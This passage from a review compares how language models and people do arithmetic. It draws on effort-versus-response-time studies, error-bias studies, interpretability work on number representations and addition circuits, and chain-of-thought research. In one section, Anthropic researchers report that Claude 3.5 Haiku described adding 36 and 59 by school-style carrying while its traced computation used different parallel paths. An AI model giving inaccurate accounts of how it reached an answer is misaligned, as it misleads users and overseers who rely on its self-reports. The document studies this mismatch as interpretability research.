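The effort setting hardly changed the length of the chains on arithmetic, so the three rounds nearly repeat the same 16 comparisons, and the 48 cases are not independent tests. Even so, 16 out of 16 in the first round would be very unlikely if token counts were unrelated to difficulty.

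It is less clear that the pattern is specifically human. A program that adds column by column and prints each step would also write more when there are three numbers instead of two, when the numbers are longer, and when there is a carry. The three contrasts show that token counts rise with the number of steps in the problem, as does the time people take.

People were significantly slower on sums with a carry when the problems were in digits, but not when they were in words. The larger model's token counts showed the same pattern at all three settings, and the smaller model's did not. Hu and Wang argue that a mere habit of writing at length would not reproduce this detail, or reproduce it better in a larger model. The result is interesting, but the evidence is limited. Finding a significant effect in one format and not in the other does not show that the effect differs between them, and there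 are only two models, both from one family.

Hu and Wang's findings also help with the dispute about two-digit numbers. Vankov and colleagues found the difference far too small to match people's, while Hu and Wang looked mainly at its direction and found that it was right. Both findings can be true if the model's effort rises where a person's does, but by much less.

Hu and Wang's experiment only weakly supports their conclusion that the correlations with human times are not a coincidence. They reason that a coincidence should not survive an intervention, and the correlations stayed the same at all three effort settings. But a setting that barely alters the length of the chains would leave the correlations unchanged whatever their cause. The same problem applies to part of the accuracy result in Vankov and colleagues' letter. In arithmetic, at least, the informative condition is the one with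 no chain of thought.

### Where the match comes from

Vankov and colleagues propose that models copy the length of the demonstrations they learned from. This can be tested on distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one's output. Six distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 learned from the larger model's chains of thought, whose length follows how hard people find a problem. If imitation were enough, the distilled models should have learned this match along with the style.

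They did not. Hu and colleagues correlated human times with token counts for 14 models on the six tasks in the table above and averaged the results:

| Models | Average correlation with human times |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart | 0.56 |
| Six smaller models before distillation | 0.53 |
| The same six after distillation | 0.34 |

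Distillation raised the smaller models' average accuracy from 85.7% to 90.0%, but it made the way they spread their effort less human-like.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the match emerges when a model learns by reinforcement, because this training preserves long chains only if they help to reach a correct answer. The middle rows of the table fit this poorly. Models without that training reach 0.53 and 0.56 when prompted to think step by step, which is most of the way to 0.64. The match seems to come mainly from something more ordinary, perhaps just that harder problems take more words to work through, and this kind of distillation seems to disrupt it.

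Their account of the disruption is also incomplete. They found that distilled models used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as before, and they describe this as a fixed multiplier that applies regardless of difficulty. But they correlate the logarithm of the token count with human times, and multiplying every count by 2.44 adds the same amount to every logarithm, which leaves the correlation unchanged. Distillation must also have changed which problems received the longer chains.

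A study of abductive reasoning also supports the view that reasoning models have no great advantage here. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 120 people and eight models short stories with a gap in the middle and asked which of two explanations filled it better. A model could learn that certain forms of syllogism or sum are hard and write more in response, but these stories have no such markers. People took longer over longer items, so Arthur removed the effect of length from the correlations between human and model effort. The adjusted correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for the seven reasoning models. The correlation was 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 160 stories.

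Within arithmetic, a model can also write more on an easier question than on a harder one. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, gave DeepSeek-R1 a squaring question and a longer question that asked it to do a sum first and then square. The model wrote 1,197 tokens on average for the squaring alone and 817 for the two steps together, and it was less accurate on the squaring alone (38% against 50%). A person would be unlikely to finish both steps sooner than the squaring alone.

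That single example was chosen to illustrate the problem, and the broader results are more favourable. Zhang and colleagues wrote 40 problem templates and made 30 versions of each. The first version required one application of a rule, and each later version required one more. Averaged over the templates, the length of the chains of thought grew steadily with the number of applications. The rank correlation was above 0.96 for 10 of the 11 models and 0.875 for the other.

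The models did worse on a test of whether effort adds up. Zhang and colleagues joined two unrelated mathematics questions into one prompt, which should take about as many tokens as the two questions take separately. Across 250 pairs, the actual count was above or below that total by an average of 32% to 53%, depending on the model. But they compared the models with an ideal reasoner, not with people, whose times for two questions in a row may not add up neatly either.

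There is fairly good evidence that, on the sums and puzzles psychologists use, reasoning models tend to write more where people take longer. This tendency leaves much of the variation unexplained, and some ordinary models show it almost as strongly. Some researchers also doubt that the link between the length of a model's answer and the difficulty of the problem would hold outside familiar problems. Palod, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) tested the link by training models from scratch on written solution steps, and in *Performative Thinking?* they call the correlation "brittle".

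### Children's errors

A model might divide its effort as people do and still make mistakes in different places. Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving as Human Learners?*, tested this with arithmetic word problems. They divided solving a problem into three stages: understanding the text, planning the solution, and carrying out the arithmetic. For each stage, they chose a difficulty that researchers have found in children and generated new problems to test whether language models shared it.

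Children have more trouble understanding a word problem when one of its words suggests the wrong operation. For example, "Anna has 5 apples. She has 3 more than Ben. How many does Ben have?" contains the word "more" but requires subtraction. Children do better if the text says that Ben has 3 fewer than Anna. The models showed the same bias.

Children find it easier to plan solutions to problems in which things change hands than to problems that compare quantities, even when the arithmetic is the same. "Anna has 5 apples and gives 3 to Ben" is easier than "Anna has 5 apples and Ben has 3 fewer", though both require calculating 5 − 3. The models showed the same bias.

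At the last stage, the difficulty was the carry effect, and the models did not have it.

This supports the claim that models are human-like in making the same errors as people, but only for the parts of the task that depend on language. That makes sense if the biases come from the text the models learned from, since people wrote it and wording that misleads a child may also be less common in it. The carry effect in people comes from working through columns and holding a digit in mind, so we wouldn't expect it in a model that adds by another method.

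The apparent conflict with Hu and Wang, whose larger model did write more for sums with a carry, arises because the two studies measured different things. Opedal and colleagues looked at whether models from 2024 or earlier answered correctly, while Hu and Wang looked at the length of a newer reasoning model's written work. A model that writes an extra line for the carry and then gets the sum right shows a human-like pattern of effort but doesn't make the human errors.

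The evidence from puzzles designed to trip people up is also mixed. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* reports that OpenAI's earlier models began to make such intuitive mistakes as they grew larger, but that ChatGPT stopped making them. A similarity that disappears in the next generation of models is weak evidence that models and people think in the same way.

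*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) altered puzzles of this kind. In the originals, several workers make a product together, so the number of workers matters. In the altered versions, they walk somewhere together, so the number of workers doesn't affect how long it takes. The change made the puzzles easier for people and harder for the models. In 52.8% of their wrong answers, the models still included the number of people in the calculation, as the original puzzle required. These mistakes fit Kambhampati's account of retrieval better than they fit the human-like view.

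Models may also be making too few errors to compare with people's, at least in simple arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1, for example, got all 84 sums in digits right. The comparison still works on harder material such as Arthur's story task, though that task contains no numbers. The stories DeepSeek-R1 got wrong were also harder for people, who were right 47.8% of the time on those items and 82.5% of the time on the ones it got right.

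### A sense of how large numbers are

If models represent numbers on something like a mental number line, they are partly human-like in the most demanding sense, which concerns representations.

Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, looked for the distance effect (numbers that are far apart are easier to compare) in GPT-3. They used the model's confidence instead of response time, measuring it as the probability of the correct answer divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". When they asked directly which of two numbers was larger, this share was too close to 1 to vary, so they made the question harder by first stating that x is one number and y is another, and then asking whether x is less than y.

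With that change, GPT-3's confidence rose with the distance between the numbers, and with the difference in size between two animals, such as an ant and a whale. Its confidence did not rise with the distance between letters in the alphabet, and it was higher for neighbouring months than for distant ones. The effect seems to have applied to size and not to order in general.

GPT-3 was more confident about hundreds than about single digits, so comparing "one hundred" with "two hundred" was easier for it than comparing "one" with "two". This fits the human pattern less well, because the ratio effect predicts that people would find the two pairs equally hard.

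GPT-3 also linked small numbers with the word "left" and large ones with "right". Similarly, people respond faster to small numbers with their left hand. Since GPT-3 has no hands, it must have learned the association from text. Shaki and colleagues ask whether the model imitated such effects or reinvented them. Either is possible for the distance effect, and the model's confidence alone can't show which happened.

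In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999, about a million ratings per model. They then tried to predict the ratings from two kinds of distance between the numbers.

One measure was the distance between two numbers on a logarithmic scale, as on a compressed number line. The other was the number of digits one would have to change, insert or delete to turn one number into the other. The two measures can conflict. For example, 331 is closer in value to 357 than to 231, but it differs from 231 by one digit and from 357 by two.

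Numerical distance alone accounted for 61% of the variation in the ratings, digit distance alone for 21%, and the two together for 73%. A linear number line fit the ratings less well than the logarithmic one. For Llama 3.1 70B, numerical distance explained far more of the variation than digit distance (78% against 11%), while for GPT-4o the two were close (43% against 36%).

When the prompt specified that the items were integers, the digits had less influence, but the effect did not disappear. Marjieh and colleagues also asked models which of two test tubes had a concentration closer to a target, with values like those above. Similarity between the digits sometimes led the models to choose the wrong tube.

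The logarithmic part of this result is human-like, and it concerns representations rather than effort. One would expect the digit part from a system that learned numbers as text, where 911 may be a quantity or a telephone number. People may share it, since 331 and 231 may also look alike to them at a glance.

A model's ratings could follow a logarithmic scale even if the model doesn't store numbers that way, so *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Zhimin Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined hidden states. It covered four models, the early BERT and GPT-2 and the later Qwen2.5 and its mathematical version, and compared their hidden states for the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences such as "I have a total of 3 apples." In nearly every context, the hidden states of two numbers were less similar the further apart the numbers were, and similarity followed the ratio between the numbers almost perfectly.

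The size effect, an advantage for small numbers, was less consistent. BERT showed it in all the contexts. Qwen2.5-Math showed it in sentences about the next number or a number greater than another, but not in sentences about the previous number or a number smaller than another.

If numbers are represented on a single compressed number line, the distance and size effects should appear together, because both follow from the spacing of the numbers. If one can occur without the other, they may have separate causes, as Krajcsi and Kojouharova propose for people. *Symbolic Number Comparison Is Not Processed by the Analog Number System* also disputes the number-line account for written numbers, arguing that they produce different distance and size effects than sets of objects do. So the irregular size effect in Qwen2.5-Math is evidence against human-like number processing only if people use such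 a number line.

The models also represented "3" and "three" in different regions, although the numbers were arranged similarly in each. In Qwen2.5-Math, the direction that encodes whether a number is odd or even is almost at right angles to the one that encodes its size. Hidden states can therefore hold several facts about a number at once, including its size. An approximate position on a number line is enough to compare or estimate numbers, but not to get the final digit of an exact sum such as 38 + 26.

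## The case that models compute by methods unlike ours

Researchers who think models really compute, but by methods unlike ours, rely on experiments with hidden states. In the most common kind, called patching, they copy part of a hidden state from a run on one sum into a run on another and check whether the answer changes as they predicted. Nearly all of these experiments use direct answers to short sums.

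Each layer of a model has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP works on one token at a time. It consists of thousands of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the token's hidden state and adds a small contribution to that state.

### Numbers as angles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B) on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98% right and the other two about 80%. In all three, the hidden state for a number was close to a combination of nine quantities: the number itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of four periods.

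hidden state of *a* ≈ *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)], with *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

*C* is a matrix, fitted to each model, that spreads these nine quantities over the thousands of numbers in a hidden state. The cosine and sine for one period place *a* on a circle, like the hand of a clock that returns to the top after *T* steps. On the circle with period 10, a number's position depends only on its last digit, so 6, 16 and 26 share a position. The circle with period 2 shows whether a number is odd or even. A circle combined with the straight line for *a* makes a spiral, or helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a helix.

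With numbers in this form, a model can add them by adding angles. On the circle with period 10, each unit is worth 36°. After full turns are removed, 36 lies at 216° and 59 at 324°. Together they make 540°, which is one full turn and 180°, the position of 5. So 36 + 59 ends in 5. The other circles work in the same way:

| Period | Degrees per unit | 36 | 59 | Total, less full turns | What it says about the sum |
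|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 36° | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

This method involves no carrying. The ten that a schoolchild would carry is a full turn on the period-10 circle, so it doesn't change the position there, and the period-100 circle already includes it. In principle the period-100 circle gives the whole answer, but 94 and 96 are only 3.6° from 95, so a small error would make the answer wrong. Neighbouring numbers are on opposite sides of the period-2 circle, which makes them easier to tell apart.

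Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks trained to do arithmetic with remainders. They traced it in most detail in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers replaced a number's hidden state with one calculated from the helix formula. At the layer where this worked best, it had 86% of the effect of copying in the real hidden state. A replacement built from nine quantities picked by a standard compression method had 74% of the effect, and one built from a polynomial in *a* had 37%. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect. These results are good evidence that the model uses the helix's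 circles.

The evidence that the model adds the angles is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark suppose that it uses a trigonometric identity such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, but they could not find where it does so. Small networks can also use the same circles to add by a different procedure, called the Pizza algorithm. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for the sum influenced the answer less than in the other two models.

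### Rough size and exact remainder

A year earlier, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had reported similar periodic components in GPT-2-XL, an older model trained further on sums of numbers up to 260. The trained model got 99.7% of new sums right. Zhou, Fu and colleagues named the components Fourier features, after the mathematical method for splitting a pattern into waves.

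Zhou and colleagues read off the answer the model would have given after each of its 48 layers. Between layers 20 and 30, that answer was often within 10 of the right number but seldom exact. Waves with long periods gave the approximate size of the sum, and waves with short periods gave exact remainders, such as whether the sum was odd or even. The researchers then filtered out one kind of wave at a time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

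| Where they filtered | Without long periods | Without short periods |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1 | 78.4 |
| MLPs only | 35.9 | 98.1 |
| Both | 5.9 | 27.1 |

The two removals also caused different errors. When the MLPs lost their long periods, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was right but the size was wrong. When attention lost its short periods, the answers were off by less than 6. A model that had memorised its answers would be unlikely to fail in these two distinct ways.

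Zhou and colleagues attribute remainder calculations mostly to attention, whereas in GPT-J the MLPs seem to do nearly all the adding. Both findings may be right, since the models and their training differ.

They also looked for signs of the same method in closed models. Every wrong sum from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was off by a multiple of 10, as were 93% of GPT-J's. A model would make such errors if it got the remainder after division by 10 right but the size of the sum wrong. A person who forgets to carry can make the same errors, so we can't tell from them which method a model uses.

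### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024, computes a sum. The method replaces the model's neurons with "features", which are easier to interpret, and maps which features influence which others. The researchers then check parts of the map by suppressing or swapping features in the real model.

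"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a "lookup table" feature for that pair, and then to a feature for sums ending in 5. The two results combine to give 95. The rough estimate was off by three, but the answer was still correct because the nearest other numbers ending in 5 are 85 and 105.

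When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had used the school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, "carrying the 1", and then adding the tens. They traced the sum in that conversation too and found the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written but developed its way of adding separately. Claude gave its explanation after answering directly, so it was describing work it had already done, not writing out steps to reach the answer.

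The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that isn't an arithmetic problem, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so the year that comes next in the citation is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 pushed the model toward answering 9 but also fed a later step that produced 27. The model apparently has general machinery for adding and uses it wherever the text requires a sum, even as one step of a longer calculation.

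Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are among those successes. The two paths are therefore one way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, and it may have others.

### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined individual neurons in four models, including Llama 3 8B, for all four basic operations. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama responds because the result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond when a number is even, when it falls in a certain range, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number. Each neuron slightly raises the probability of the answers that fit its rule, or passes information on to later layers. The right answer, 158, becomes the most probable because it fits many rules at once.

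About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for the model to answer correctly. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems the rule covers, and by less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons in each layer whose rules applied to a particular problem brought accuracy close to zero.

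Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of unconnected rules of thumb, rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. The researchers chose the kinds of rule themselves by looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that such categories may reflect how people think about numbers more than how the models process them.

Their analysis of Llama's mistakes also bears on the claim that models retrieve patterns. More of the relevant neurons applied to the problems Llama got wrong than to those it got right, but together they favoured the correct answer slightly less. Its errors therefore seem to come from weak or inconsistent rules. If they came from gaps in a store of rules, the model should fail on problems that few rules cover.

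### A circuit for each digit

*Modular Arithmetic* suggests that the computation is more orderly. It reports that neurons responding to the digits in one position form largely separate groups, or circuits, for the units, tens and hundreds. This is surprising in Llama 3, where 578 is a single token.

They then ran the model on 347 + 231 (which is 578) but replaced the units circuit's activity with its activity from 261 + 512 (which is 773). The model answered 573, with only the last digit changed. Since 573 is the answer to neither problem, the model must have put it together from parts rather than found a similar sum in memory.

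But such clean swaps often failed. In Llama 3 8B, the answer changed exactly as predicted in 51% of cases for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the much larger Llama 3 70B, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The circuits are also very large, together including about 60% of the MLP neurons in the average layer of Llama 3 8B.

The main experiments used only sums without a carry. In a follow-up, the researchers took the activity of the units circuit from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, and put it into 347 + 231. If the circuit had passed on the carry, the answer should have become 582, but the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. The units circuit thus supplies the 2, and some other part of the model must handle the carried 1, whereas in school addition both digits come from the same step.

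### Six months after August

A person who wants to know which month is six months after August might count through the months or picture them in a circle. Llama 3.1 8B also represents the months in a circle, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it answers by adding numbers rather than by moving six places around the circle. It converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February.

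They located the addition in layer 18. When they copied the relevant part of the hidden state there from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from a question about six months after August into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 both have the answer September, but copying from them into addition problems produced 9 and 21, so the model still had the full sum at that layer. Questions about weekdays and hours gave similar results.

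The same experiment shows that Llama sometimes adds correctly but then fails to convert the total into a month. It often gives the wrong answer to questions such as twenty months after October, but 63% of the copies from questions it had answered wrongly produced the correct sum (30 in this case).

About 0.2% of the MLP neurons in layer 18, 28 in all, perform most of this computation. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other MLP neurons reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups by period, and each group computes the sum on its own circle. Two of them deal with whether numbers are odd or even, and switching those two off made the model more likely to answer with a number next to the correct one.

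*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, where many of these researchers work, calls the group an "addition module" but describes the explanation as incomplete. To make the model answer with a different month, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size, which suggests that something else also influences the answer. Feucht and colleagues studied only this model and did not establish how it turns 14 into February.

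A method specific to months would use a circle with period 12, on which 14 and 2 share a position without any conversion. Llama does not seem to develop such a circle easily. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), it answered every question correctly when the total was 12 or less, but only 36.3% of questions with totals up to 96. Further training on the task mainly sharpened the circles it already had, with periods 2, 5 and 10.

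### Do the accounts conflict?

Several of these accounts describe the same models. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B appear in both the Clock study and the heuristics study, and every main account except Anthropic's and the one by Zhou and colleagues covers a Llama 3 or 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. So the differences between the accounts can't be explained by each kind of model having its own method.

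Some of the differences between these accounts are a matter of scale. For example, a neuron might respond when a sum leaves remainder 4 after division by 5, that is, when the sum ends in 4 or 9. Nikankin and colleagues would count this neuron as a heuristic. *Modular Arithmetic* suggests that such neurons are fragments of the units circuit, and a small check of the most responsive neurons supports this. Feucht and colleagues would group it with the neurons that work on the period-5 circle.

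Looking up a pair of digits and adding angles are also compatible, and which one a researcher finds depends on whether they examine single neurons or the neurons' total. One of the 28 neurons, for example, multiplies two inputs together. In questions about hours, one input is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 after division by 5. On its own, this neuron works like an entry in an addition table. But its contribution to the hidden state is an arrow on the period-5 circle, and the arrows from all the neurons in its group add up to one that points at the right remainder.

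The estimates of how many neurons matter are harder to reconcile. They range from 28 in one layer, to 200 in each of 16 layers, to more than half of a layer's neurons. They partly measure different things. *Modular Arithmetic* selected neurons whose activity varies with the digits, and many of those may contribute little to the answer. Switching neurons off is a better test of whether the model needs them, and the results of that test support the smaller numbers.

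There is also disagreement about how models compute the higher digits. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to get the 9 in 95 from the rough size of the sum, while separate digit circuits would calculate it from the tens. Sums without a carry can hardly distinguish these methods, because the hundreds digit of a number like 578 also gives its rough size. The tens digit would be more informative. It was the hardest digit to swap in both Llama models, as one might expect if it has no circuit of its own, but the easiest to swap in OLMo 2 7B.

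Whether this counts as an algorithm depends partly on how strictly one uses the word. "Bag" seems too loose a term for neurons that specialize by period and whose contributions add up to the right position on each circle. But the parts are imprecise, and the model still gets some two-digit sums wrong, which a correct program never would. The experiments show that models combine parts into answers they may never have seen, which counts against Kambhampati's view that models mostly retrieve patterns. They also show that many of these parts are themselves learned patterns.

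### Where the number codes come from

The periodic codes are common across models. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that the 63 strongest waves in their number codes were the same in all eight. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a value from hidden states, on six of these models. Probes designed for wave-like codes recovered numbers from ordinary sentences with more than 90% accuracy in most cases, and a probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on others.

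Probes trained on bare arithmetic prompts worked poorly on ordinary sentences, but probes trained on sentences worked on both. Most studies of addition use bare prompts such as "36 + 59 =", so their findings may not fully apply to word problems.

*Convergent Evolution* found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system it examined that had learned from ordinary text, including simple word statistics that predate large language models. The peaks appear even in a count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people favour round numbers. So a peak on its own doesn't show that a model has learned anything useful about numbers.

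The researchers trained a modern network and an older type, an LSTM, on the same text. The LSTM had a larger peak at period 10, but a probe could recover the last digit of about 87% of numbers from the modern network's codes and did no better than chance on the LSTM's. In the LSTM, the positions of numbers with the same last digit were so spread out that they overlapped with the positions of numbers ending in other digits. A peak at period 10 guarantees only that the average positions for different last digits are not all the same.

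Usable codes are nevertheless widespread. In models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters, probes recover remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. In the experimental networks, their accuracy for division by 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance. Shuffling the numbers in the training text, so that they no longer matched the words around them, made the codes much less usable. Models evidently learn these codes partly from what people write about particular numbers.

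The codes help with addition. A small GPT-2 that Zhou and colleagues trained on sums alone reached 54% accuracy, but it reached 100% in all five runs when they gave it number codes from a model trained on ordinary text.

The models' periods come from the human practice of writing numbers in tens, though the circles themselves may look alien. *Convergent Evolution* describes networks trained only on six-digit sums. In base 10 they learned remainders for 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15 for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, where the problem cannot be split this way because 2 is the only prime factor, they learned no usable remainders.

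### How small networks learn to carry

Experimenters can analyse a small network trained only on addition much more completely than a commercial model. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained two-layer networks to add numbers of 5, 6 or 10 digits. Each digit was a separate token, and the networks wrote the answer from left to right.

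The first digit is then the hardest. In 55555 + 44445 = 100000, the leading 1 depends on a carry that starts in the units column and passes through every column. An earlier one-layer network got about 99% of sums right but failed when a carry had to pass through several columns, as in 77778 + 22222.

The two-layer networks sort each pair of digits into one of three cases:

- If the pair adds up to 10 or more, the column definitely produces a carry.
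- If it adds up to exactly 9, the column produces a carry only if it receives one.
- If it adds up to 8 or less, the column produces no carry.

In 55555 + 44445, the columns from left to right add up to 9, 9, 9, 9 and 10. The last column produces a carry, which makes each of the others carry too, so the answer begins with 1. The networks compute this before they output the first digit. For each later digit, they add the two digits in the column, drop any ten, and add 1 if the column to the right produces a carry.

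All seven networks that Quirke and colleagues trained on addition in this way learned the same method and made at most one error in a million sums. The training data contained extra examples of rare long carries, which probably helped. The method is an algorithm, and it uses decimal digits and carries as people do. But the networks work out the carries in advance, whereas a person with a pencil would work them out one by one from the right.

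We can't infer that large language models do the same, because what a network learns depends heavily on how it receives its numbers. *Convergent Evolution* reports that when networks were trained on sums in which every number was a single token, their codes differed from one run to the next, and some runs never learned to generalise. The networks consistently learned usable remainders when numbers were split over several tokens, because each token of the answer is itself a remainder after division by 1,000.

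### Beyond short sums

Most of the evidence comes from small open models adding two- or three-digit numbers, and much less of it concerns multiplication. Nikankin and colleagues also found heuristics for multiplication, but only for products that fit in one token. In GPT-J, the helix explained addition better than it explained multiplication by 1.5. For multiplication, it had 66% of the effect of the real hidden state, compared with 85% for the standard compression, so Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the model may use some other structure for this task.

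There is also reason to expect the method for sums to fail on long multiplication. An estimate within five and the last digit are enough to identify 36 + 59. For 4,821 × 37, which is 178,377, an estimate within 1% and the correct last digit would leave more than 350 candidates. A model with only these two paths would tend to get the first and last digits of a product right and the middle digits wrong. GPT-3's shortcuts followed exactly this pattern in experiments by Dziri and colleagues.

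Gemma 2 9B writes the answer to a sum one digit at a time. It seems to have a dominant circuit for the digit it is about to write and a smaller one for the digit after it. *Modular Arithmetic* suggests that the smaller circuit checks for a carry. If the model looks only one digit ahead, it should miss carries that start further to the right, as in 555 + 445.

The most capable model in this group of studies is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was lightweight even in 2024, so the studies do not cover frontier models. Models with hundreds of billions of parameters do contain usable number codes, but finding a code does not establish which procedure a model uses, as the LSTM and the months both show. Digit swaps succeeded less often in Llama 3 70B, which could mean that larger models have more backup paths or that the method for finding circuits works less well on them.

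A reasoning model can also avoid the problem by writing out a long sum column by column. Its text would then follow the method people learn in school, but the model might still compute each small step, such as 6 + 9, in a way people don't, using circles and lookup tables.

### Do people add like this too?

These methods are unlike ours by the usual standard, column addition. But practised adults don't always add in columns in their heads, as their reports in the *Give or Take* experiment suggest. Someone might add 36 and 59 by subtracting 1 from 36 + 60, then check the last digit by noticing that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Lindsey and colleagues point out that many people have memorised the table of one-digit sums, as Claude has. In the triple-code model, people also have separate systems for estimating sizes and for recalling exact facts, similar to Claude's two paths.

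Kantamneni and Tegmark similarly compare the circles in models to decimal digits, which are also a periodic code, with periods 10, 100 and so on. People use digits instead of a slide rule because digits are more precise. The two researchers suggest that models may use circles for the same reason, since GPT-J's straight-line code for size is too noisy for exact sums.

Some differences between people and models remain. People can tell odd numbers from even, but nothing in the psychological research described above suggests that they work out the remainder after dividing by 5 whenever they add, or that they calculate on several circles at once. A person who knows that August is the eighth month might well add 6 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February, but would probably not find the conversion harder than the sum.

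The evidence about models is also more direct than the evidence about people. Researchers can switch off 28 neurons in Llama and see it fail at sums, while much of what they know about adults' strategies comes from response times and from what people say they did. If adults count through small sums without noticing, as Thevenot and Barrouillet suspect, those who say they remembered the answer are making the same kind of mistake Claude made when it said it had carried the one.

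## What chain-of-thought prompting showed

A model that adds 36 and 59 in one pass can't write down intermediate steps. In 2021 and 2022, researchers found that the models of the time solved far more problems when they could write them down. Some of the models' apparent inability to reason therefore depended on how people asked the question. The finding also started a debate about what the written steps do.

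### Scratchpads

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained models to write out long addition. For 29 + 57, the training text showed 9 + 7 giving 6 with a carry of 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 giving 8 with no carry, and then the answer, 86. The team called the space for these steps a scratchpad.

The models had up to a billion parameters (adjustable settings) and were trained on numbers of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad learned to add, while models trained on answers alone did not, even at the largest size. On nine- and ten-digit numbers, models without a scratchpad failed completely, and models with one improved with size. GPT-3 still failed at larger multiplications after Dziri and colleagues trained it on the written steps, but one or two extra digits in a sum is a much smaller step beyond the training examples.

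A scratchpad also helped a model that was given only four solved examples. It evaluated 8.8% of polynomials correctly when it answered directly and 20.1% when it worked out each term first. But a scratchpad helps little if the model can't yet write the steps correctly. When Nye and colleagues trained a model on only 374 real computer programs to predict their results, it did worse with a scratchpad (5%) than without (10%).

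### Eight worked examples

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did without the extra training. They put eight solved problems into the prompt ahead of the new question and varied only whether the solutions included steps. Here is one of their examples, slightly shortened:

| | Prompt without steps | Prompt with steps |
|---|---|---|
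| Solved example: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many does he have? | The answer is 11. | Roger started with 5. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |
| What the model wrote about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 | The answer is 27. | They had 23 − 20 = 3. They bought 6 more, so 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |

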